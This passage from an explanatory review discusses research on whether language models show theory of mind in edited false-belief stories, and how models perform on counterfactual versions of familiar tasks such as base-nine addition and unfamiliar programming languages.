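| Model | Single questions right | Stories with every question right |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 76% | 53% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | 79% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70% | 42% |
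| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 75% | 57% |
| Commonest answer | 32% | 25% |

These models did much better than the simple method, so they used a good deal of information from the stories. GPT-4 did slightly worse than text-davinci-003, the model Ullman had tested, even though it did clearly better on Kosinski's own tests.

To find out why, Shapira and colleagues scored OpenAI's models separately on each kind of edit. They used multiple-choice prompts that began with a solved example from another dataset to show the format, and they averaged the scores on the two belief questions. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the unedited cat-type stories and 83.3% on the edit in which somebody tells the character about the move. On the other three edits it did worse than text-davinci-002, a model more than a year older.

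| Edit to the cat-type stories | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 71.4% | 0% |
| Transparent containers | 66.7% | 0% |

Each of these figures comes from at most 20 stories, but a score of zero is still informative because a model guessing between two containers would be right about half the time. If GPT-4 chose a container each time, it always chose the wrong one, which suggests a consistent rule, such as that the character will look where he left the object. However, the newer chat models sometimes answered "both" or "none of the above", and some of the errors may be replies of this kind. Shapira and colleagues got similar results when they ran the questions several times, and they argue that a robust ability should survive a change of format in any case.

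Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why newer models might do worse. People seldom write down what is obvious, so a model trained on their text may favour surprising continuations over plain ones, such as a character simply seeing where the cat is. The newer models also had extra training in following instructions and being helpful, which might lead them to treat every detail as relevant, including a false label that the character can't read. Shapira and colleagues tested neither explanation. If the second is right, the failure comes partly from how the model interprets the storyteller's intent, and only partly from how it reasons about the character.

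On the popcorn-type stories, nearly all of OpenAI's models did well when the label was correct. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 did much worse than the older models when the character could not read the label or had written it. Shapira and colleagues contradict themselves on the transparent containers, listing them both among the items on which the newer models improved and among those on which they declined.

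Good results on the true-belief stories are weaker evidence of theory of mind than they seem, because the label in those stories is right and a model could pass by always repeating it. The same model would also pass Kosinski's original stories, where the label is wrong but Sam has nothing else to go on. Of these stories, only Ullman's edits can expose this shortcut, because in them Sam's belief differs from the label. Shapira and colleagues point to another possible shortcut, which is to answer with the last content mentioned, since that is usually correct in the true-belief stories.

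A cat-type example avoids the label problem. Natalie and Michal are in a room, and Natalie puts a ring in box A. Michal then moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would most likely look in box A because she had not seen Michal move the ring, though the story doesn't say that. ChatGPT answered correctly when Natalie left the room before the ring was moved, even though that version is supposed to be harder.

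The same weakness appeared in stories outside Kosinski's set. Shapira and colleagues took 30 stories from ToMi and turned the questions into unfinished sentences like Kosinski's. ToMi is a collection of computer-generated stories about moved objects, which sometimes leave out or repeat information. Text-davinci-003 correctly answered every question about where the object really was, but only 61.6% of the questions about where a character would look for it. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 100% and 73.3%. Both models therefore followed the events but made errors about what the characters believed.

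Shapira and colleagues also found fault with the original evidence. When they ran Kosinski's published code, GPT-3.5 solved 17 or 18 of the 20 cat-type stories, depending on how they counted one oddly phrased answer, whereas he had reported all 20. That difference is minor, but the close resemblance among the 40 stories is a more serious problem. In one, a bottle of beer is labeled "wine", and in another, a hard drive full of audio files is labeled "video files". The two stories match almost sentence for sentence, so solving both is only slightly better evidence than solving one. The same problem limits Shapira and colleagues' own set, which consists of those 40 stories and variations on them.

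The two critical studies, by Ullman and by Shapira and colleagues, assume that people would get the edited stories right, but neither reports a human score. Researchers who later collected human scores found that they were not perfect. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) states the assumption cautiously, describing the edits as alterations that people would "likely" not be sensitive to.

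### Kosinski's reply

Kosinski responded in later versions of his paper. His first objection is that claims about a model need statistics rather than examples, whereas Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios that GPT-3.5 failed. He compares tasks a model cannot solve to white swans and tasks it can solve to black ones. Finding a few white swans doesn't prove that there are no black swans, or show the proportion of each.

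This describes Ullman's paper fairly, but it is a weaker answer to Shapira and colleagues, who had applied the same edits across the whole set and counted the results. Kosinski cites their study among those that found abilities resembling theory of mind in language models. They did report some such abilities, but their main conclusion was that these were far from robust.

The term "true-belief scenarios" also does not quite fit all eight of Ullman's edits. In one, Sam cannot read and so has no basis for any belief about the bag. In the last cat story, the main change is whom the question is about.

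Kosinski also argues that no experiment can prove that an ability is absent, because a study can only fail to find it. GPT-3.5 may therefore still have had a theory of mind, but its success on the stories is not good evidence that it did, because a simple shortcut could also solve them.

His remaining objection is that a model may fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. He recalls an intelligence-test question that underprivileged children got wrong because they did not know what a regatta was. GPT-3.5 may likewise have failed with transparent containers because it did not understand transparency. Ma, Gao and Xu (2023) raise a similar doubt in *ToMChallenges*. They write that to solve the transparent-bag story, a model needs to know what such a bag reveals and judge whether Sam will trust the label or her own eyes. They add that a valid test should require the solver to keep its own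 knowledge separate from the character's. In the transparent-bag story, both the model and Sam know the bag contains popcorn, so a model could pass by stating the facts and ignoring Sam.

Because a model could have answered correctly by ignoring Sam, a pass would show less, but the failure is harder to excuse. The argument about transparency also fits some edits better than others. In the popcorn story, Ullman wrote that you can see what is inside, so the model did not have to work this out from the word "transparent". The cat story has no such statement, so the argument is more plausible there. It does not apply to the edits involving the trusted friend, the phone call or the question about Mark.

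Whether theory of mind includes recognizing that someone can see through a bag depends partly on how it is defined. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) uses a classification from research on children that includes working out what another person can see and understanding that people gain knowledge by seeing. Under that classification, inferring "Sam knows it is popcorn" from "Sam can see the popcorn" is part of theory of mind, while inferring "Sam can see the popcorn" from "clear plastic" also takes ordinary knowledge about materials. A wrong final answer does not show which step went wrong, and later experimenters separated the two steps.

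### What the true-belief controls cover

Kosinski's most substantial response was to change the test, and he credits critics with exposing shortcomings in his first version. The revised version includes true-belief controls, which address the same concern as Ullman's edits but only partly overlap with them.

| Ullman's edit | Closest control in Kosinski's revised test | What the control leaves out |
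|---|---|---|
| Transparent bag | Sam opens the bag and looks inside | Working out that she can see in without opening it |
| Sam cannot read | None | Ignoring a label that means nothing to her |
| Trusted friend | A cousin phones Sam after she has read the label | Reading the label after hearing the truth |
| Sam wrote the label | None | Knowing the contents because she packed them |
| Transparent containers | John watches Mark move the cat | Seeing where the cat is without having seen the move |
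| "On" instead of "in" | John watches Mark move the cat | The same |
| Phone call before the move | Mark phones afterwards to say where the cat is | Relying on an announced plan |
| Question about Mark | None | Keeping track of a second person |

Kosinski used two further controls, one story in which the bag is correctly labelled and another in which Mark puts the cat back where it was. These do little to exclude shortcuts, because a model can pass the first by always repeating the label and the second by always naming the place where John left the cat. The same shortcuts work when the contents and the label, or the two containers, are swapped.

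The controls in which the character looks, watches or hears the truth are more demanding, and GPT-4's success on them is real evidence. To solve a task, it had to change its answer when the character learned the facts, which a model that always repeats the label could not do. GPT-4 gave "popcorn" 88.5% in the control where Sam looks into the bag and then reads the label, compared with more than 99% in the other two controls for that story. The difference may reflect the effect Ullman had noticed with labels that come last, though it comes from a single story.

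A model could also pass all these controls with a slightly better shortcut. It would name the truth if the story states that the character looked, watched or was told, and otherwise name the label or the original place. This rule is a modest piece of theory of mind, because it connects what people believe with what they have seen and heard. But it would fail when the story doesn't state that connection, as with a transparent box or a bag that Sam packed herself. GPT-4's scores on Shapira and colleagues' cat-type stories resemble this pattern. It scored 83.3% when somebody tells the character about the move and 0% when the character only has to look. The match is suggestive at best, since they tested the March 2023 version with multiple-choice questions and Kosinski tested the June version with unfinished sentences.

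Kosinski's revised test thus rules out the crudest explanation of GPT-4's success, but none of its stories require the solver to infer what a character can see. Pang and colleagues were still asking for such a story in July 2025. They took their idea of a transparent container from chimpanzee research that used goggles to test whether an ape can infer from its own experience what a competitor sees.

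## The edited stories tried on later models

By early 2026, researchers had tested both reasoning models and older ones on stories edited in the ways Ullman had used. The reasoning models handled most kinds of edit but still did badly on two, both of which depend on what a character can see. The wording of the new stories may partly explain this.

### New stories for the old edits

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without thinking. Ullman's stories had been public for almost three years and could have entered the models' training data, so the researchers wrote a new story for each edit. In the counterpart to the popcorn story, Jake, who loves shoes, finds a box of children's toys labelled "nike shoes". In the counterpart to the cat story, Adu puts a flower somewhere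 and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower.

Each story has two questions. A model earned full marks if its answer and its reasoning were both right, and half marks if the reasoning came close or if it changed its answer when the researchers asked why. The table shows the average score across the two questions, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Edit | Claude, thinking | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini | Claude, no thinking |
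|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box with a false label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Character cannot read | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Trusted friend | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Character wrote the label | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Phone call before the move | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Transparent containers | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "On" instead of "in" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 had failed nearly all of these edits in Ullman's version, so the improvement is large. Thinking also seems to have helped, since Claude got every point on the first five edits with thinking and 70% of the points without it. In the story where Jake packs the toys and writes the label himself, Claude without thinking first replied that the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer, saying that people don't forget what they have just put in a box.

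De Haan and colleagues conclude from such cases that the model already had what it needed to solve the problem but did not reliably find the right line of reasoning. They think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable, without giving it a new kind of reasoning about minds. The comparison is only weak evidence for this. They acknowledge that Claude with thinking switched off is not the same as Claude before its reasoning training. GPT-5 and the non-thinking Claude were also asked the follow-up question, which gave them a chance to change their answers, while models that displayed their reasoning were not.

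### Whether the failed answers were wrong

In the "on" story, Adu puts the flower on a chest and leaves. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves too. Adu comes back into the room, not knowing what happened while he was away. The flower is in plain view, so the expected answer is that he will look on the suitcase and think the flower is there. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the edit is trivial only for someone who can picture the scene, which is harder for a model working from the text.

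But their story leaves out the sentence in Ullman's version where John "looks around the room" before the question comes, so we know that John has seen the cat but not whether Adu has seen the flower. The question of where Adu "will look for" the flower even suggests that he hasn't seen it yet, since people don't search for something in front of them. On that reading, he would start with the chest, where he left it. One can also argue that people usually notice what is in plain view when they enter a room, which would make the suitcase the better answer, especially to the question of what he thinks. Both readings are reasonable, so the zeros in the last row are weak evidence of a failure.

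The answer key for the transparent containers has the same weakness. In the new story, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, again with no mention of Adu looking. De Haan and colleagues did not repeat Ullman's check, in which he added that the character looks around.

A third answer key is doubtful for a different reason. In the story written for the character who cannot read, Jake is driving to Leiden and comes to a sign he can't read, with Leiden to the left and Amsterdam to the right. One question is which way he will turn. The story doesn't give enough information to answer it, yet GPT-5 received no marks for its answer.

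Each edit also has only one story, so a row of zeros or ones shows only that five runs all failed or all passed on the same few sentences. Still, GPT-4 had scored zero on the same two edits in 2023, across up to 20 stories each, which makes it more likely that the weakness is real. A fair test would need many stories that state plainly that the character looks.

### Ten kinds of edit on six older models

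In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote a larger set of seven basic false-belief stories, with up to ten edited versions of each. They generated 16 questions per version from a template, as Kosinski had done, for a total of 1,088 including controls. Five of the ten edits follow Ullman and the rest are new. In one new edit, Esther has told her parents that she loves chocolate truffles and no other sweets, not even liquorice. They give her a box with a card saying they are sure she will like it, and when she shakes it she hears small pieces inside. The box contains liquorice, but she should expect truffles.

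The researchers tested six openly available models, asking once for a direct answer and once for a chain of thought. With direct answers, the six models' average accuracy on the false-belief questions was 67% for the unedited stories and 50% overall. With a chain of thought, it rose to 90% and 54%, so writing out the steps helped much more on the unedited stories. The averages differ widely between edits.

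| Edit | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 89.6% |
| Question about another character | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated information added | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| A known trickster gives false information | 36.1% | 61.1% |
| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% |
| Character cannot interpret the label | 35.4% | 27.1% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 32.9% | 24.2% |
| Belief inferred from likes and dislikes | 37.6% | 25.5% |

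Unrelated details did almost no harm, so longer stories alone do not explain the drop on the other edits. Scores well below 50% on the edits about seeing suggest that the models tended to give the familiar answer, as GPT-4 did in 2023. A chain of thought made this worse for the "on" edit. Nickel and colleagues think that a model writing many steps may fail to use an early detail, such as the character being unable to read.

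The six models tested, Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mixtral, Yi and DBRX, were released in 2023 and 2024, so these results don't establish how current models would perform. Nickel and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they could not control the form of those models' chains of thought, and excluded GPT, Claude and Gemini so that others could reproduce the work. Llama 3 did much better than the older Llama 2. When answering directly, Llama 3 scored 100% on unedited stories and 62.5% overall, while Llama 2 scored 61.5% and 46.6%.

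The models also had to reply in a structured data format, and for the chain of thought they had to record the character's belief after every sentence. The researchers discarded malformed replies. Judging by the percentages, each model's score on each edit probably comes from 14 questions or fewer, and there are no human scores for comparison. Nickel and colleagues would have called a model's theory of mind robust if the model scored above 50% on all ten edits. None did, but Llama 3 and DBRX scored above 50% on at least half of them.

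### Reasoning models that assume the belief is false

The early reasoning models made a different mistake on stories in which no character holds a false belief. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used 600 questions about true and false beliefs from a reworded version of ToMi, the collection of computer-generated stories about moved objects. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini have an "effort" setting that controls how much they write before answering.

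| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 76.0% | 58.0% | 67.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |

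At high effort, o3-mini answered almost all the false-belief questions correctly but got more than 70% of the supposedly easier questions wrong. If each story has two possible answers and a solver can't tell the two kinds of story apart, its two scores will add up to 100%, because treating a fraction p of all stories as false-belief stories earns it p on those stories and 1 − p on the others. o3-mini's scores add up to 128% at low and high effort and 129% at medium. So it could tell the stories apart to some extent, but extra effort did not make it better at this, only more inclined to answer that the character was mistaken.

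This looks like the script that Ullman suspected GPT-3.5 of having learned, in which an object moves and someone is therefore wrong about where it is. A model that writes at length has more opportunity to recognise such a story, as Claude did with the flower. The script is only a hypothesis, because OpenAI has not released the training data. Kim and colleagues propose studying how reinforcement learning affects the trade-off, but it can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro shifted in the same direction when the researchers just asked them for a chain of thought. More effort doesn't always make things worse either, since o1 improved on true beliefs from 37% to 49% as its effort rose.

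The weakness also depended on the stories. On BigToM, another collection of stories about beliefs and actions, o1 and o3-mini scored between 95% and 99%. Kim and colleagues had kept only the BigToM items on which more than 90% of human annotators agreed. The rewording of ToMi had made its actions harder to follow, so some of the errors on ToMi may come from misreading who was in the room.

The researchers' own remedy indicates that, at least for these models, much of the difficulty lay in keeping track of what the character had seen. For each step of a story, a program prompts the model for what the character perceived and for four guesses about what the character believes, then gives more weight to guesses that fit the character's next action. With the resulting notes, GPT-4o scored 84.5% on false beliefs and 67.5% on true ones, compared with 76% and 58% with an ordinary chain of thought.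 When the researchers removed the question about perception, the average score fell by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model.

### "Training away" a failure

A later model may pass an edited story because it reasons better or, as Ullman feared, because its developers trained it on the published failure. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* calls the second possibility "training away". It raises the score without changing the method, like adding each missed answer to a memorised multiplication table.

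Training away is a kind of contamination, but new test items protect against it less well than against other kinds. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, researchers have to send the items there, and the developer may use them in a later update. The model's name can stay the same, so the model can seem to have learned to reason about minds between two tests. The paper recommends open models, which researchers can keep in a fixed state.

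Fixing a model's version prevents later updates but doesn't remove earlier training data. DeepSeek released R1 almost two years after Ullman's paper, so discussions of transparent popcorn bags may well have been in its training data. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories, but a transparent shoe box with a false label is still very close to a transparent popcorn bag with one, so it is unclear whether the successes in their table came from exposure to such discussions.

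The newer models mostly failed the "on" edit and the transparent containers. Ullman published both in the same paper as the other edits, with the intended answers, so models that had memorised the whole paper should have answered these two correctly as well. The failures are weak evidence against wholesale memorisation, but they don't rule out training on some of the edits.

### Using beliefs to act

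All of these tests ask a model to predict what a character thinks or does. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call this literal theory of mind and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to another agent. People who can predict what an opponent will do normally act on the prediction, so a test for people can measure literal theory of mind and assume that the functional kind comes with it. The researchers argue that this assumption fails for language models.

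Their simplest example is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measure regret, the best possible reward minus the reward the player got. Averaged over T rounds, this is (1/T) Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), where r*ₜ is the best possible reward in round t and rₜ is the player's. Perfect play gives a regret of 0, and random play gives 1.

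| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played about as badly as if it had chosen at random. Llama 3 did better, but even when the researchers told it the opponent's next move, its regret was 0.24, three times that of the counting program. The small version of DeepSeek R1 played very well despite predicting poorly, but it was much less consistent against partners that responded to its moves. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, its regret against such a partner was 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the counting program, although it beat that program in a coordination game.

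*Agentic Large Language Models* lists this "knowing-doing gap" among the main criticisms of theory-of-mind tests. The gap shows that a model can predict correctly and still not act sensibly. It is less clear that the game measures theory of mind, since a program that counts moves can win it without representing anyone's beliefs. Some of the models' trouble came from the long prompts. Llama 3's regret when it knew the next move fell to 0.10 after the payoff table was removed and a reminder to maximise its reward was added.

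Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, tied actions to beliefs more closely. In one simulated scene, a character asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. A listener who knows about the handle should say that the window won't open, and one who doesn't know should try to open it. If both characters know, and each knows that the other does, the question may be literally about whether the window still opens. The researchers ran 200 such simulations in November 2024, and the model often chose actions that did not fit the characters' beliefs. However, they used GPT-4o-mini, a small model without reasoning training.

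Persuasion requires more planning. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game in which a persuader tries to get another player to choose a particular one of three proposals. The other player lacks four facts about the proposals. The persuader has to disclose some and withhold others, because the other player would choose a different proposal if it had them all. The other player is a program that chooses rationally from the information it has, and it reports that information and its preferences if the persuader asks.

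In one condition, the persuader could see the other player's knowledge and preferences from the start. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of these games and people won 22%. In the other condition, the persuader had to find out what the other player knew and wanted. People won 29% of those games, while o1-preview's success rate was 11 points lower and not reliably better than disclosing facts at random. The model seldom asked questions, and its first message disclosed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for people. People asked about everything the other player knew and wanted in about 40% of games, and none of the language models did so in more than 23%.

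Moore and colleagues conclude that people have a causal model of other minds that the language models lack, but their follow-up trials complicate this. A hint that it might want to ask about preferences did not help o1-preview win. But it won 60% of the time after seeing one well-played game, and 80% when it had to choose each move from a fixed menu of asking and disclosing. These trials, which had only 20 games each, suggest that o1-preview could plan the questions and use what it learned about the other player, but did not start asking on its own. The human results are also hard to interpret, because a persuader may have to track up to 17 pieces of information and some participants never won.

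A newer model has outperformed people on at least one such test. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can bring about beliefs in others through planning and action. On its false-belief tasks, GPT-5 did 25 percentage points better than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 21 points worse. The reported differences imply success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku never succeeded. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their results vary too much to support any general statement about what language models of that generation could do.

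## Familiar tasks under changed rules

The false-belief stories test a single ability, and readers can dispute what some of the characters should believe. In a study posted in 2023 and published in 2024, Wu and colleagues tested a wider range of abilities with tasks whose answers are mostly beyond dispute. They made counterfactual versions of eleven familiar tasks by changing a default rule in each, such as the use of base ten in arithmetic.

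### One sum in two bases

To add 27 and 62, a solver adds each column from the right and carries whenever a sum is too large for one digit. In base ten, 7 + 2 is 9 and 2 + 6 is 8, so nothing carries and the answer is 89. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, so the solver carries as soon as a column reaches nine. Here 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, then 2 + 6 + 1 also gives 0 and carries 1, and the answer is 100. To check this in base ten, 27 becomes 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 becomes 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9², which is written as 100 in base nine.

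Wu and colleagues gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 1,000 two-digit sums in each number base they tested. With chain-of-thought prompting, it got 98.2% right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine.

### The eleven tasks

The table shows GPT-4's scores with a chain of thought, except for writing programs, where the researchers asked only for code. A range means they tried several changed rules.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule |
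|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98.2% | 38.6–74.0% |
| Say what a Python program prints | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Write a Python program | The same | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | English words in another order | 76.0% | 66.0–70.0% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises defy common sense ("All corgis are reptiles") | 98.8% | 82.7% |
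| Give the coordinates of objects in a room | Compass directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98.0% | 9.0–71.0% |
| Write code that draws an object | The object is flipped or rotated | 86.0% | 47.0–52.0% |
| Finger a guitar chord | One or two strings tuned differently | 42.5% | 10.0–25.8% |
| Name a note in a famous melody | Another key | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
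| Complete a set in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% |

GPT-4 did worse under every changed rule, though the size of the drop varied widely. On most tasks, it and the other three models (GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2) still scored above chance, which suggests that some of what they had learned carried over.

Chess is a doubtful case. GPT-4 saw the first two moves by each side and had to say whether all four were legal. In ordinary chess, White can advance the king's pawn and then move the bishop beside the king one square diagonally. After the bishops and knights are swapped, a knight stands there and can't make that move. Half of the 400 openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 scored 53.6% with the swapped pieces, which is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. The other models scored about 60% or less even on ordinary chess, so their scores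 had little room to fall.

In SET, each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number. Three cards form a set if, for each feature, they are all the same or all different. The researchers showed 12 cards, named two members of a set and asked for the third. In the changed game, exactly two of the three cards must have the same number, while the rule for the other features is unchanged. GPT-4 scored 61%, far above the roughly 10% expected from picking one of the other ten cards at random.

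However, the changed game is also somewhat harder. Two cards determine the third under the usual rule, but the new rule always leaves two possible numbers for the third card, so the solver has to look for two candidates instead of one. Some of the 39-point drop may come from this extra search.

### Whether the models had understood the new rule

Wu and colleagues gave the models a comprehension check for each changed rule. They asked what number comes next in base nine, where the knights and bishops start in the changed chess, and whether three given cards form a valid set in SET. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right for base nine, 100% for chess and 96% for SET.

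Misunderstanding the rules therefore explains little of GPT-4's drop on these tasks. Even if it had used the wrong base one time in ten in each of the two columns, it would have got about 81% of the sums right (0.9 × 0.9), more than twice its actual score. But the check does not show that GPT-4 could apply the rule consistently throughout a longer problem. A model may give the knights' starting squares correctly and still use the ordinary arrangement when it evaluates a move.

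The weaker models are harder to judge. Claude got 47.5% on the base-nine check and 0.9% on the sums, so it may not have properly understood what base nine meant. Wu and colleagues reply that this is a sign of dependence on the usual rule, because Claude answered the same easy question perfectly in base ten. That is reasonable, but it means the failure was as much in understanding the instructions as in addition.

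### Common and uncommon rules

The models did better when the changed rule was one that had probably appeared in their training data. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, and GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, compared with 38.6% in base 9 and 56.5% in base 11. Closeness to the usual rule can't explain this, because 9 and 11 are closer to ten. In the room task, GPT-4 scored 71% when north and south changed places and at most 24% under the other changes. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because its training data included many graphics programs in which the vertical axis points down.

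The pattern is weaker on some tasks. On guitar, GPT-4 did best with drop D, a popular tuning that lowers one string, but its score of 25.8% was barely above the 24.2% it got with a rarer tuning. On four-digit sums, its score in base 16 fell to 9.1%, below its 14.6% in base 9, though it still scored 83.4% in base 10. Familiarity with a base seems to have helped more with short sums than with long ones.

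### What the drop shows

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models' abilities rest at least partly on procedures that work only under the usual rule, but they don't claim that the models merely recite. Models that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the changed ones too, so they think a model's ordinary score helps predict how it will do elsewhere. PaLM-2 was an exception in the room task. Its score rose from 84% to 91% when the directions were turned by 180 degrees, while GPT-4's fell from 98% to 9%.

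The main reply is that people also slow down or make mistakes under unfamiliar rules. Few adults could add as fast in base nine as in base ten, but nobody concludes that they can't add. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse in a fixed time, but expect them to succeed given enough time to reason and revise. They didn't test people, so this remains a hypothesis. They also acknowledge that it is hard to guarantee that the original and altered tasks are equally difficult. For example, sums have more digits on average in base nine, and many musicians take an extra step to name a note in a new key, recalling it in the usual key and then converting it.

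*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), a later study, shows how easily unfamiliarity and difficulty can be confused. It compared familiar positions with randomly arranged ones, and models made more illegal moves in the random positions. But the player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions and only 0.4% of the familiar ones, and a player in check has few legal moves. In random positions with check, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning still moved illegally 21.9% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 99.3% of the time. Without check, the lowest rate for any model was 0.9%. Excluding positions with check reduced the difference between familiar and random positions but did not eliminate it.

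Partial success is also evidence of some general procedure, although how much it proves is disputed. The best evidence in Wu and colleagues' results comes from a trial that put solved sums in the prompt. With one example, GPT-4's score in base nine rose from 38.6% to 48.1%, and with 16 it reached 88.4%. Its parameters did not change, so it must already have had most of what base-nine addition requires. Wu and colleagues stress that this was still below the 99.9% GPT-4 scored in base ten with 16 examples.

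Other researchers removed the instructions. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), the prompt contains a few sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 4 + 3 = 8, and the model has to continue the pattern. Every model tested did so to some extent. This is a milder change than a new number base, because a model can add as usual and then add one more.

### The same method on reasoning models

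Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest to rerunning the original tasks when they gave Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems to newer models in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*. GPT-5 scored 82.7 and o4-mini 80.9 on the final answers. These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 38.6%, because they are F1 scores, which penalise both wrong and missing items, and because the models also received a breakdown of each problem into causes and effects.

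*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to programs in a small language based on C. The model reads the formal rules of the language and predicts the final values of a program's variables. In one changed version, familiar symbols exchange meanings, so that "+" means subtraction. In another, rare symbols from an ancient Caucasian script replace the familiar ones. The table shows results for short programs written by people, with the rules given in one of the two notations the researchers used.

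| Model | Usual symbols | Exchanged meanings | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, chain of thought | 78% | 2% | 38% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Every model except Gemini did worse when "+" meant subtraction than when the symbol had no clear prior meaning. The models therefore had more trouble setting aside an old rule than learning a new one. Thimmaiah and colleagues also checked comprehension by having the models match each rule to a description of it, and most got nearly everything right.

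Gemini's result shows that a language model can follow the changed rules almost perfectly, at least in short programs. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, it scored 69% with the usual symbols and 26% with exchanged meanings. Longer programs give a model many more chances to revert to the old meaning. Notation also affected how well models handled exchanged meanings. QwQ scored 71% on these under one notation and 7% under the other, although it scored 98% with the usual symbols under both.

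### More time and better tools

Wu and colleagues expected people to succeed under new rules if they had time to revise, and two studies from 2026 gave models a similar opportunity. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on writing programs in deliberately awkward languages such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands for moving along a strip of memory and changing its contents. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the awkward languages. Given only the documentation, GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the problems in Brainfuck.

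In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), models could run and debug their code any number of times before submitting it. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 99.7% of the problems across four unfamiliar languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. For Brainfuck, one of the four, both models often wrote Python programs that generated the code, without being told to, instead of writing it directly. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29, and Opus went from 64 to 27.

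These languages are harder than Python by design, so the gap in the first study exaggerates the effect of unfamiliarity. The second study shows that a model's first attempt can greatly understate what it can do. It shows less clearly that the models learned to work under the new rules, because they turned much of the problem back into Python. Wu and colleagues consider converting a task back to its usual form a possible shortcut, so they told models not to use ready-made rotation functions in the drawing task. But people do much the same when they convert a base-nine sum to base ten, and a program that generates correct Brainfuck has to get Brainfuck's rules right.

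### Puzzles in disguised languages

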